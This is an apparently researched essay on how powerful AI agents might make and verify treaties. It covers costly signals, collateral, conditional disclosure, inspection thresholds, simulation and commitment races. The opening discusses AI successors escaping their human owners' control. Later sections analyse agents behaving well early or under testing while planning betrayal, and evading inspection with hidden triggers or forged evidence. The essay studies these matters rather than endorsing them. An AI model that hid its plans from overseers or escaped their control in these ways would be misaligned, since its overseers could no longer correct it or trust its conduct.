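Dai's 2019 argument implies that the agents best suited to merging may be the ones that humans can't control. Suppose A's human owners can switch A off or rewrite it, while no one controls B. If the owners have the same powers over the successor, they could rewrite it to pursue only A's goal, and B would lose everything it had contributed. Without those powers, they would lose control of everything A contributed, and an agent that really accepts correction would not arrange that without their knowledge.

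The owners could take part in the bargaining. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the AI that represents the United States reports the negotiations to the White House, which accepts the deal. A and B could also give the successor an off switch that works only if both A's owners and B agree. This would protect B, but the owners would have less control than before, because B could block a shutdown.

In a discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes*, one commenter proposed that the United States and China build a single superintelligence together, which would also solve the problem of enforcing a deal between them. Another replied that if the two countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build one until there is broad agreement on how to do so safely.

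An arbitrator would be easier to combine with human control, because A's owners could keep their powers over A without gaining any over B. The treaty could require the owners to notify B before changing A, and could release B from its obligations if they make the change. But B would also have to judge what the owners intend, and it can't inspect their minds the way it inspects A's code.

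## Costly signals, collateral and voluntary disclosure

B can see what A's human owners are willing to give up for a treaty, even though it can't read their minds. If A can't make sense of B's weights, it can likewise learn about B from what B is willing to give up. An action is a *costly signal* if it conveys information because some senders would have to give up too much to take it.

### Education as a signal

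In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, some applicants produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and the employer pays people what it expects them to produce. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive ones half as much.

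Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting the education then raises an applicant's pay by 1. The less productive applicants won't get it if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if *y*\*/2 is below 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly.

Sorting people this way can be wasteful. A requirement of 1.9 units of education sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1 but costs more to meet. If each group makes up half of the applicants, an employer with no information would pay everyone 1.5. With the signal, even the more productive applicants keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

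Spence also showed that education can't separate the groups if it costs them the same. Everyone may still have to get it, because employers treat its absence as a bad sign. Two AI powers could similarly keep making expensive gestures of goodwill without either learning anything from them.

### When a traitor can afford the same signal

Suppose an honest agent will keep the treaty once A trusts it, and a traitor will break it. A separating signal has to meet two conditions:

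- It costs an honest agent no more than A's trust is worth to that agent.
- It costs a traitor at least as much as A's trust is worth to the traitor.

In Spence's example, passing as productive is worth the same to everyone, so any difference in the signal's cost is enough to separate productive workers from unproductive ones. In a treaty, being trusted is usually worth more to a traitor than to an honest agent. In the game from the first section, it raises an honest agent's payoff from 1 to 3 and a traitor's from 1 to 5.

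Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to an honest agent and 30 to a traitor. B offers to prove its honesty by destroying some of its factories. An honest agent and a traitor would lose the same amount by doing this.

| Cost of the signal | Honest agent | Traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | Sends it | Sends it |
| Between 10 and 30 | Doesn't send it | Sends it |
| More than 30 | Doesn't send it | Doesn't send it |

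A traitor can afford any signal that an honest agent can. If the signal costs between 10 and 30, sending it is even evidence of bad intentions. Signalling can work only if at least one of the assumptions changes:

- The signal could cost a traitor more, in this case at least three times as much. Scrapping weapons that are useful only for attack might qualify, since an honest agent has little use for them.
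- A traitor could gain less. If A's inspections stop three quarters of betrayals before they pay off, trust is worth only 7.5 to a traitor, and a signal costing between 7.5 and 10 will separate the two. But the honest agent then keeps at most 2.5 of its 10.
- An honest agent could gain more. If it expects five such treaties in a row, trust is worth 50 to it, and it can afford a signal that a traitor who strikes at once can't. However, a traitor who keeps four treaties and breaks the fifth gets 4 × 10 + 30 = 70.
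- The cost could depend on what the sender does later. An honest agent can accept a penalty of 30 for betrayal because it will never have to pay.

A also has to know how much B gives up by sending the signal. Destroying ten factories is a large sacrifice if B has only twenty, but a small one if it has hidden a thousand more. Scrapping its missiles is also a small sacrifice if B has secretly invented a better weapon.

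### Sinking costs and tying hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for leaders to make a threat or promise believable. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public pledge that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

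Real signals often impose a cost on the sender and also change its prospects in a conflict. Mobilising troops, for example, costs money and makes victory more likely if war comes. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) found that bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types of costly signal by separating when the sender bears the cost from whether the size of that cost depends on the sender's later conduct. The table applies all four types to a treaty.

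| | B pays whatever it does later | What B pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **B pays now** | Sunk costs: B destroys ten of its factories | Reducible costs: B hands over a deposit and gets it back if it keeps the treaty |
| **B pays later** | Instalment costs: B pays for A's inspectors every year | Tied hands: B suffers a penalty if it breaks the treaty |

In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. An AI may judge such signals differently from the people in these experiments.

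Sunk costs can't distinguish an honest agent from a traitor when one values trust at 10 and the other at 30, because both pay the same amount. Paying in instalments may be even worse, since a traitor can stop paying once it attacks. Deposits and penalties are more promising because they fall mainly on traitors. But agent B has no voters to punish it, so something else would have to impose the penalty.

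### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

A can also look at B's record, which requires no new sacrifice from B. Spence groups such records with fixed traits, because nobody can change them afterwards. But B could choose its behavior while making the record, and it may have known that A would read it.

If the stakes rise over time, most agents have a reason to behave well early on, whatever they plan to do later. Suppose half of all agents in B's position are traitors, and all of the agents, traitors or not, behave perfectly for the first 1,000 rounds. Then half of the agents with perfect records are traitors. The problem is worst when two agents are competing to expand, since one may eventually be able to wipe out the other.

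B can have a strong reason to wait before betraying A. With the payoffs from the first section, a round of cooperation is worth 2 more to B than mutual defection, and a successful betrayal is worth 4 more. Let *p* be the probability that there will be another round, and *r* the size of its stakes relative to this round's. B gets 4 by betraying A now and 2 + 4*pr* on average by cooperating now and betraying A in the next round. Waiting is better whenever *pr* is more than one half. If *p* is 0.9, B will wait even if the next round's stakes are only 56 percent of this round's. If the stakes are doubling every round, A can learn almost nothing about B's plans from B's good behaviour.

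People learn a lot from small acts of honesty partly because most humans find it hard to switch between honesty and lying. An AI may not have this difficulty. Among very different minds, the meaning of small acts could even depend on convention. For example, a society might accept constant lying about small matters as the sign that an agent will be honest about important ones.

The problem partly corrects itself, though. If A gives little weight to small acts of honesty, traitors have less reason to fake them, so those acts become better evidence again. Once these effects balance, good behaviour is still some evidence of honesty.

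### Stakes that are neither too low nor too high

A could instead choose the stakes so that a traitor would rather betray it early. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy agents can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain a two-round version of his model, with these payoffs:

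| | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | The other exploits it | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign agent** | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Hostile agent** | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. Each agent knows its own type and thinks the other is benign with probability *t*. If only benign agents cooperate in the first round, they can recognise each other and cooperate again in the second.

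A hostile agent that cooperates in the first round loses α, whatever the other side does, but has a chance *t* of gaining 2 in the second round by betraying a benign agent. It therefore reveals itself in the first round only if α is at least 2*t*. A benign agent loses α by cooperating with a hostile one and gains α by cooperating with a benign one. When *t* is below one half, its expected loss in the first round is therefore α(1 − 2*t*). It accepts this loss if its expected gain in the second round, 2*t*, is at least as large.

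| Initial trust *t* | First-round stakes that separate the types, as a share of the second round's |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% to 200% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 1% | 2.00% to 2.04% |

There is always a suitable range, but it becomes very narrow when initial trust is low, and A then has to know B's payoffs accurately to stay within it. The test may also have to be uncomfortably large. If *t* is one third, A has to risk at least two thirds as much in the first round as in the second.

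Yoder and Haynes tried the game on 321 people, mostly students. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60 percent of cooperative first moves came from benign players, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the model predicts. But when initial trust was one third, these pairs still ended in conflict 60 to 80 percent of the time at those stakes. More calculating agents might come closer to the model's predictions.

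### Splitting one large risk into many small ones

Agents can also use early dealings to make important outcomes depend on many small interactions instead of a few large ones. In an example from *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, two partners each put in $10 at a time instead of a million dollars at once. A partner who runs off with the money gains only $10 and gives up a possible half a million. In *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson studied partners who can choose the stakes. The best arrangements generally start small and grow, and traitors reveal themselves quickly. Good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first.

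The main limit in the $10 example is the cost of each transaction. Exchanging a million dollars in steps of $10 takes 100,000 steps, so if each side spends $1 checking each step, it spends $100,000, a tenth of the total. With steps of $1,000, each side spends $1,000 on checking but risks $1,000 at each step. AIs could probably carry out and check each step much more cheaply than people can, which would allow smaller steps.

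Dividing a risk into small steps doesn't always make each step low-risk. Suppose A has 100 missiles and needs 20 to deter B. If A dismantles one at a time, the first 80 steps are fairly safe, but the next one leaves A unable to deter B. Small steps protect A only if none of them gives B a decisive advantage.

### Collateral and hostages

Collateral is an asset that B hands over and loses if it breaks the treaty. A hostage serves the same purpose, but its value depends mainly on how much the giver cares about it. An honest agent expects to get either one back, so the losses can fall almost entirely on agents that break the treaty.

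Collateral works only if someone can detect a betrayal. If A detects betrayals with probability *q*, and a betrayal is worth 30 to a traitor, collateral worth 30/*q* is enough to remove the expected gain. Posting collateral can also hurt an honest agent, which might, for example, lose 5 percent of the collateral's value because it can't use the asset in the meantime, and have a 2 percent chance of losing all of it through a false accusation.

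| Chance of detecting a betrayal | Collateral needed | Expected cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 4.2 |
| 25% | 120 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 300 | 21 |

The honest agent would refuse the last of these arrangements, because trust is worth only 10 to it. With these numbers, A has to detect at least about 21 percent of betrayals for collateral to work. Collateral can therefore make up for mediocre inspections, but if inspections are very poor, the required collateral costs the honest agent more than trust is worth to it.

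The asset also has to stay out of B's reach. If B can destroy A by breaking the treaty, it can probably take back anything A is holding. A third party strong enough to resist B, and with no reason to side with either agent, could hold the asset instead. B also can't post more than it owns, so a betrayal that would win it the whole world may be worth more to B than any collateral it could offer.

Custody also creates risks for B. If A holds chips or fuel that it could use itself, it may be tempted to invent a violation and keep them. A hostage that matters only to B, such as a monument that B wants to preserve, would remove this temptation, but A might still threaten to destroy it to force concessions. A would also have to know that B cares about the monument, which requires some knowledge of B's goals. Data makes a poor hostage because B could secretly keep another copy.

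The parties could let a simple device destroy the asset when its sensors detect a violation. Both sides can understand such a device, and nobody profits from a false accusation. But the device can enforce only terms that its sensors can measure. Automatic systems also make mistakes. For example, unusual weather has set off false alarms in nuclear early-warning systems.

### Why silence can be informative

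B may have private information that would help the two sides reach a deal, such as the strength of its army. If B can prove such a fact but chooses not to, A can draw conclusions from its silence. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this result, called *unravelling*, to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose B's strength is 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, each equally likely, and A offers terms that match the strength it expects:

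1. If B stays silent whatever its strength, A assumes the average, 60. A B with a strength of 80 or 100 would do better by proving it.
2. Silence now suggests a strength of 20, 40 or 60, which average 40. A B with a strength of 60 therefore proves it too.
3. The average for a silent B falls to 30, so a B with a strength of 40 also speaks up.
4. Only the weakest B has no reason to disclose its strength, and its silence gives it away.

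The same reasoning can apply to intentions. If honest agents can easily prove that they will keep a treaty, A can treat another agent's refusal to prove this as a sign that it does not intend to keep the treaty.

Unravelling stops early if B loses too much by proving its strength. If it loses 25, a B with a strength of 60 would end up with 35, less than the 40 it gets by staying silent with the two weaker types. Unravelling can also fail if A doesn't know whether B can prove anything. B may sincerely intend to keep the treaty but have a mind too complicated for anyone to prove this, so its silence would be weak evidence of bad faith.

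### When disclosure exposes a weakness

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which disclosure fails because it would help an attacker. Suppose A and B are bargaining over territory worth 100, and war would cost each side 20. A strong B would win a war 60 percent of the time, so war is worth 40 to it. A weak B would win 20 percent of the time, so war is worth nothing to it. A thinks there is a 25 percent chance that B is strong.

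If A offers B 40, B will accept whether it is strong or weak, and A keeps 60. If A offers nothing, a weak B gives in and A gets all 100, but a strong B fights and A gets 20 on average. Offering nothing therefore gives A an average of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. This is more than 60, so A offers nothing, and war follows if B is strong.

A strong B could prove its strength by letting A's inspectors in, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. A would gain 10 and B would lose 30 from a sneak attack on the weak point, but A would lose 15 if it attacked the other site. Without the inspection, A has an even chance of choosing the right site and would lose 2.5 on average, so it doesn't try a sneak attack. After the inspection, A would offer B 40 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 10. B does better by refusing the inspection and fighting a war, which is worth 40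 to it.

Clifton points out that unravelling would work again if B could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. Zero-knowledge proofs allow this kind of selective disclosure for claims about data, but it may be harder for facts about an army.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

B could instead reveal everything on the condition that A has bound itself not to exploit what it learns. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent submits a *commitment device*, a rule that decides what the agent will do and what it will reveal, depending on the devices the others submit. Each device in their solution works as follows:

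1. It checks whether the other agents have submitted the agreed devices.
2. It reveals its owner's private information only to agents that have.
3. If everyone has submitted the agreed device, it carries out its part of the deal.
4. If one agent hasn't, the others punish it without telling it their secrets.

In the example, A's device could commit A to giving a strong B half of the territory and to not launching the sneak attack. B's device would then disclose B's strength and weak point. Each would get 50, whereas war would give B 40 and A 20. If B turned out to be weak, it would still get nothing, so A would do better on average than by gambling on war.

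DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. Any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each agent, given its private information, expects at least as much as it could if the others punished it without revealing their own. These include payoffs from *efficient* deals, in which no agent could do better without another doing worse.

In an earlier model by Forges (2013), agents could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove private facts, so a deal also had to give nobody a reason to lie. In some bargaining problems, no efficient deal meets that requirement. Verified disclosure removes it because a false claim would fail verification.

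The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- Agents can prove their private information and can't fake it.
- Their devices really control what they do and what they reveal.
- They agree on how likely each kind of agent was at the start.
- They can all see the same random signal, which they may need for deals that involve a lottery.

The theorem also shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. As in program games, the agents still have to choose the same one.

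The devices in the theorem recognise only exact matches, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version based on Oesterheld's simulating program. Like the original, it is slightly exploitable. If the probability of cooperating without further simulation is 1 percent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game. The programs must also be unable to detect whether they are in a simulation.

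Sharing source code creates another difficulty, because A might read B's secrets in the code before B's device has decided whether to reveal them. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the agents inspect each other, as Clifton also proposed, but inside a secure box. The copies may report only what the devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need an arbitrator, but both must trust the box, so they would probably have to build it together.

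Even a one-bit leak could do damage, because in the example A needs only one bit to know which site to attack. A's copy could send that bit by proposing a 50.1 percent share to indicate one site and a 50.2 percent share to indicate the other, or by answering slightly sooner or later. The box would therefore have to fix the format and timing of every report, and the parties would have to keep the list of possible deals short.

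## How much verification is enough, and what it costs

It may be impossible to build a box that leaks nothing or a test that never makes a mistake, but A doesn't need to be certain about B before signing a treaty. A's inspections only have to be good enough that B would expect to lose by betraying A, and how good that is depends on what B could gain.

### The detection threshold

Let *T* be what B gets by betraying a cooperative A, *R* what each side gets if both keep the treaty, and *P* what each gets if both break it. Suppose inspections reveal a planned betrayal in time with probability *q*, and A then defects too. B gets *R* by keeping the treaty and (1 − *q*)*T* + *qP* on average by planning a betrayal. Keeping the treaty is at least as good when

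*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 from the first section, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. If a successful betrayal wins 100 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 97/99, or about 0.98.

| What B gets from a successful betrayal | Detection rate needed | Share of betrayals A can afford to miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 | 75% | 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 98% | 1 in 50 |
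| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9998% | 1 in 500,000 |

False alarms raise the threshold a little. If inspections wrongly flag an honest B 10 percent of the time and the treaty then collapses, the threshold in the ordinary game rises from 50 to 55 percent. Each side's average gain from the treaty also falls from 2 points to 1.8.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) derived a similar condition to explain why people cooperate with strangers. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the other player *b*. Each player believes that the other will notice a planned defection with probability α, and will cooperate with probability β if they don't notice one. Cooperating is better if αβ*b* is greater than *c*. When β is 1, this is the threshold above.

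β, the probability B assigns to A keeping the treaty, matters because B also has doubts about A. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required detection rate is 50 percent if B is certain A will keep the treaty, and 56 percent if B thinks the chance is 80 percent. If B puts the chance below one third, no detection rate is high enough. A can therefore make its inspections of B more effective by letting B inspect A.

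How strongly inspections deter B depends on how likely B thinks it is to be caught. Capraro and Halpern cite evidence that human liars overestimate how easily others can tell they are lying, but a superintelligent B would probably not make this mistake. A has to convince B that A's inspections work without revealing how to evade them.

### Agreements over total victory

The table shows why the most important treaties need the strongest checks. A 90 percent detection rate would be excellent for a trade deal, but it isn't nearly enough if betrayal would give B everything. Reducing what an agent can gain by betrayal is often easier than improving the inspections.

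One way to lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating is to divide the stakes. Suppose the 97 extra points from a betrayal worth 100 are split equally across a hundred steps, and A will end the treaty if it catches B cheating on any of them. In the first step, B can gain 0.97 points by cheating but risks losing the treaty's whole value of 2 points, so a detection rate of 33 percent is enough. By the last step, only 0.02 points of that value remain, and the required rate is back at 98 percent. Having no fixed end to the treaty helps, because B then always has something left to lose.

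Each side can also lower the threshold by keeping some defences. Suppose these cut the prize for betrayal from 100 to 9 but take half a point from each side, which lowers *R* to 2.5. The threshold then falls from 98 to 81 percent. Complete disarmament would save the half point, but few inspection systems could support it. Collateral also lowers the threshold, because a side loses it if its betrayal fails.

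### When looking has a price

So far, the detection rate has been fixed, but an inspector can also decide whether an inspection is worth paying for. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) studied this choice in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. In their example, Alice has $100,000 and can let an AI from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI is honest, Alice and Bobble make $25,000 each. If it isn't, Alice loses her savings and Bobble gets $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first and learn exactly what it will do. The AI can't tell that it is in a simulation.

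In equilibrium, Alice simulates Bobble five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time. If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always be honest, so she would be tempted to save her money and stop, and then Bobble would cheat. Five sixths is also the detection threshold for this game, (150 − 25)/(150 − 0).

When simulation takes fewer resources, Bobble cheats less. Alice still simulates five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and not cheating.

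| Price of a simulation | How often Bobble cheats | Alice's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $23,750 |
| $7,000 | 7% | $16,250 |
| $15,000 | 15% | $6,250 |
| $20,000 | 20% | $0 |

If inspecting Bobble's AI costs more than $20,000, Alice does better by keeping her money in the bank. Below that price, Bobble makes $25,000 on average regardless of the cost of inspection, so it has a reason to make its AI cheap enough to inspect but no reason to make it any cheaper. An agent B in Bobble's position might do just enough to make inspection worthwhile and leave A to bear the remaining cost.

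Distrust can also persist when inspection is cheap. If Alice expects Bobble to cheat more than 72 percent of the time, even a $7,000 simulation isn't worth buying. She walks away, and Bobble has no reason to become more honest.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that when the only obstacle to cooperation is that one player can't trust the other, letting the first simulate the second makes a better outcome for both possible, provided simulation takes few enough resources. If the players' interests are completely opposed, simulation can help only the simulator. In other games, it can hurt both. For example, suppose two partners plan to start a business, and one of them will protect the profits with a password. If the other could simulate the choice of password, it could steal the money, so the partnership would never begin. In some games, both sides do best when simulation takes some resources,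 but not so many that it isn't worth using.

### An agent that rolls dice

These results assume that a simulation predicts the agent's exact move. But B could base its decision on a physical source of randomness that A can't predict. A would then learn only how likely B is to cheat. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) found that this can make simulation useless.

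In their version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot is honest. If it cheats, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains the same amount. Suppose Bob first plans to send a robot that is always honest. He could replace it with one that is honest 99 percent of the time, because Alice would still trust it after seeing its code. For the same reason, he could keep lowering the rate to about 83 percent, where Alice just breaks even by trusting the robot. She then can't recover the price of a simulation, so she doesn't buy one. Bob would cheat if there were no simulation, so Alice declines the deal.

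Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose that under partial trust, honesty earns each of them $10,000 and cheating costs her only $25,000. If the robot's honesty falls below about 88 percent, she switches to partial trust and Bob earns less, so he usually keeps it at 88 percent. At that level, full trust earns Alice almost $6,000 on average before she pays for the simulation. Dividing the stakes therefore also helps by giving A a milder response than cancelling the whole treaty.

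Randomness can also help by keeping the password in the earlier example secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe games in which simulation improves the outcome for both sides only if it can't predict random choices. They also proved that it is NP-hard in general to decide whether this kind of simulation makes a better outcome possible, so A and B might struggle to work out whether to allow it.

B could offer to pay for its own inspection, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this can make inspection free. An inspector whose costs are covered is still tempted to do less thorough work and keep what it saves.

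The choice of tests also matters. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) considers agents that are tested repeatedly in several scenarios and deployed only if they pass. Such an agent may behave well in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another, so A can't treat good conduct in trade talks as evidence of how the agent would behave in a military crisis.

### Whether hiding or finding gets easier

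More capable agents will be better at inspecting, but also better at hiding things. For a rough illustration, suppose A's chance of detecting a betrayal is *a*/(*a* + *h*), where *a* is the effort A puts into searching and *h* the effort B puts into hiding. If both become ten times as effective, the chance stays the same. To deter B, A's effort has to exceed B's by a factor of at least

(*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*).

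This is 1 in the ordinary game and 48.5 if a player wins 100 by betraying the other. Equal progress therefore leaves A less safe if it also increases what B gains from betrayal, for instance by giving B a faster way to win.

The balance is different for each kind of check. Adding one bit to a hidden trigger takes B almost no effort and doubles the number of inputs A would have to try. If programs become more efficient, B can do more damage with a hidden computer that is small enough to escape notice. But when B wants to pass, progress helps A, because B can use its growing abilities to find proofs and build simpler treaty programs. The difficulty of verification may therefore depend more on whether B is helping than on how intelligent the agents are.

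Some people think AIs will find agreements easy to enforce, and that the hard part will be bargaining over them. They argue that war wastes resources both sides could have shared, so two superintelligent agents would have every reason to work together on a way to avoid it. Even if their own minds were unreadable, each could build a readable representative and give it the power to act. On this view, checks only have to meet the threshold, not be perfect. But a shared interest in finding a method doesn't guarantee that one exists, and an agent that expects to win everything may not share that interest.

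Others expect AIs to remain opaque to one another. B could have forged any evidence it sends, and a more capable B would forge it better. To cheat, B needs only one method that A failed to anticipate. The limit on computation that Clifton describes could be worst between whole civilisations of AIs in the far future, because simulating one of them to learn its intentions could use more resources than a treaty saves. This argument is strongest if A needs to know what B would do in general, and weaker if a small program controls B's weapons, because A can then ignore most of B's mind.

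A third view is that nobody knows yet. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes how one AI might attach a debugger to another's processor, copy its memory, reconstruct the running program and prove things about it, but calls this a hard, unsolved problem. It cites the ways distrustful governments already deal with each other, such as exchanging hostages on neutral ground, as somewhat encouraging.

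The evidence fits this third view best for treaties where total victory is at stake, because nobody has tested a check with a 98 percent detection rate against an opponent as capable as the inspector. The optimists have a better case when the stakes are modest and B wants to be checked. A detection rate of 50 or 75 percent is much easier to reach. In the experiments on partial transparency, cautious programs also needed far less information once they accepted some risk.

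### How better commitments can do harm

Techniques that make promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose B threatens to destroy one of A's cities unless A hands over some territory, and the attack would also harm B. Once A has refused, B gains nothing by attacking, so A can treat the threat as a bluff. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, notes that the threat becomes credible if B can remove its option to back down. B could do this by showing A a program that will attack automatically if A refuses.

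Clifton adds that small improvements in credibility might make matters worse even if perfect credibility would remove some causes of war. Agents might make more threats because others are more likely to believe them, and then have to carry out those that fail.

An inspector can even lose by being able to see a commitment. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give this example, with A's payoff first:

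| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

B does better by playing left whatever A does. If A can't inspect B, it expects left, plays down and gets a payoff of 2. But if B knows that A always reads B's program before moving, B can submit a program that plays right. A's best reply is then up, which gives A 1 and B 2. Being able to inspect B therefore lowers A's payoff from 2 to 1.

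### Races to commit first

If B gains by committing before A does, A has a reason to commit even earlier. *The Commitment Races problem* compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

The $100 dispute from the first section shows how this can cause war between agents that could have settled. War is worth $30 to each side. Suppose each can either stay flexible or lock in a demand for $60 before learning what the other has done:

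- If both stay flexible, each gets $50.
- If only one locks in its demand, it gets $60 and the other gets $40.
- If both do, they fight and get $30 each.

Each side does better by locking in its demand whenever the other is less than 50 percent likely to do the same. In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each locks in its demand half the time. They go to war one time in four and get $45 each on average.

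*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) points out that a delay between making a commitment and verifying it is enough to cause such a clash. To avoid this, each AI could commit to backing down if the other's demand turns out to clash with its own, but the other would then gain by demanding more, so each may prefer to stay inflexible.

This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Suppose A uses the first definition and B the second, and they are dividing 100 units, of which A can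 use at most 60. The Nash solution gives each of them 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 37.5 and B 62.5. A insists on 50 and B on 62.5, which add up to 112.5, so they fight, each believing that it is resisting a bully.

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even superintelligent agents might not foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough, when they may not yet be very wise. They may also be able to bind themselves much more firmly than people can, by changing their own code. But the post leaves open how serious the problem is, and no experiment has shown it between very capable agents.

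*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent could escape this pressure by refusing to simulate its rival until it had settled its own commitments. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that if both sides have committed and their demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution could keep the overlap from causing a disaster.

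### Limiting the damage of a clash

Some remedies are meant to prevent incompatible commitments. Agents could agree on a waiting period before any commitment becomes binding, so that each can withdraw after seeing the other's, but they might then race over who makes the final decision. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests committing to a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split. This works if both choose the same split, but the Foundation acknowledges that it fails if they use different bargaining solutions or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

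A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the sides settle a dispute so that neither ends up worse off and at least one can end up better off, whatever they would otherwise have done. The sides don't have to agree on what is fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, give the example of two countries that claim the same newly ice-free sea passage. Each expects to win about 5 points, but no outcome gives them more than 7 in total. No fixed division can satisfy both, but they can still agree to make every possible outcome of the dispute better.

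Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this works in a version of Chicken. B has an extra option, to concede, which gives A 8 points and B nothing. B would never choose it, because swerving is always better for B. But it creates more total value than any of the usual outcomes, so the two agree on the following procedure:

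1. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. These are only tokens and have no effect by themselves.
2. If at least one of them wrote "swerve", B concedes and A pays B enough to produce the payoffs in the table.
3. If both wrote "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash. Otherwise both swerve.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs with tokens |
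|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both sides should play the new game as they would have played the old one. No outcome is worse for either of them, and a clash does much less damage. A and B can both accept the procedure even if each still expects to win by daring.

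In 2026 Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested these methods on randomly generated games. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens, safe improvements exist in almost every game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed.

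### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

A related idea is for an agent to limit the harm from threats by adopting a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it will defend as firmly as the things it really values. Clifton's example is an AI that treats a threat to simulate clouds like a threat against its overseer's real goals. If the surrogate is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will choose it, and if the threat fails and the blackmailer carries it out, nobody suffers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the proposal to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

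The blackmailer has to believe that the agent will respond to threats against its surrogate goal, which brings back the difficulty of reading goals from a mind. The agent must also be no more willing to give in than before, or it will attract more threats. It might adopt a second surrogate to protect the first, then another, and concede more each time.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) describes programs that renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand. If the demands clash and both programs can renegotiate, each proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. For example, two AIs that demand 50 and 80 percent might still fight for control, but without setting off the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used. Under certain assumptions, each agent has an incentive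 to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had fully given in to the other's demands.

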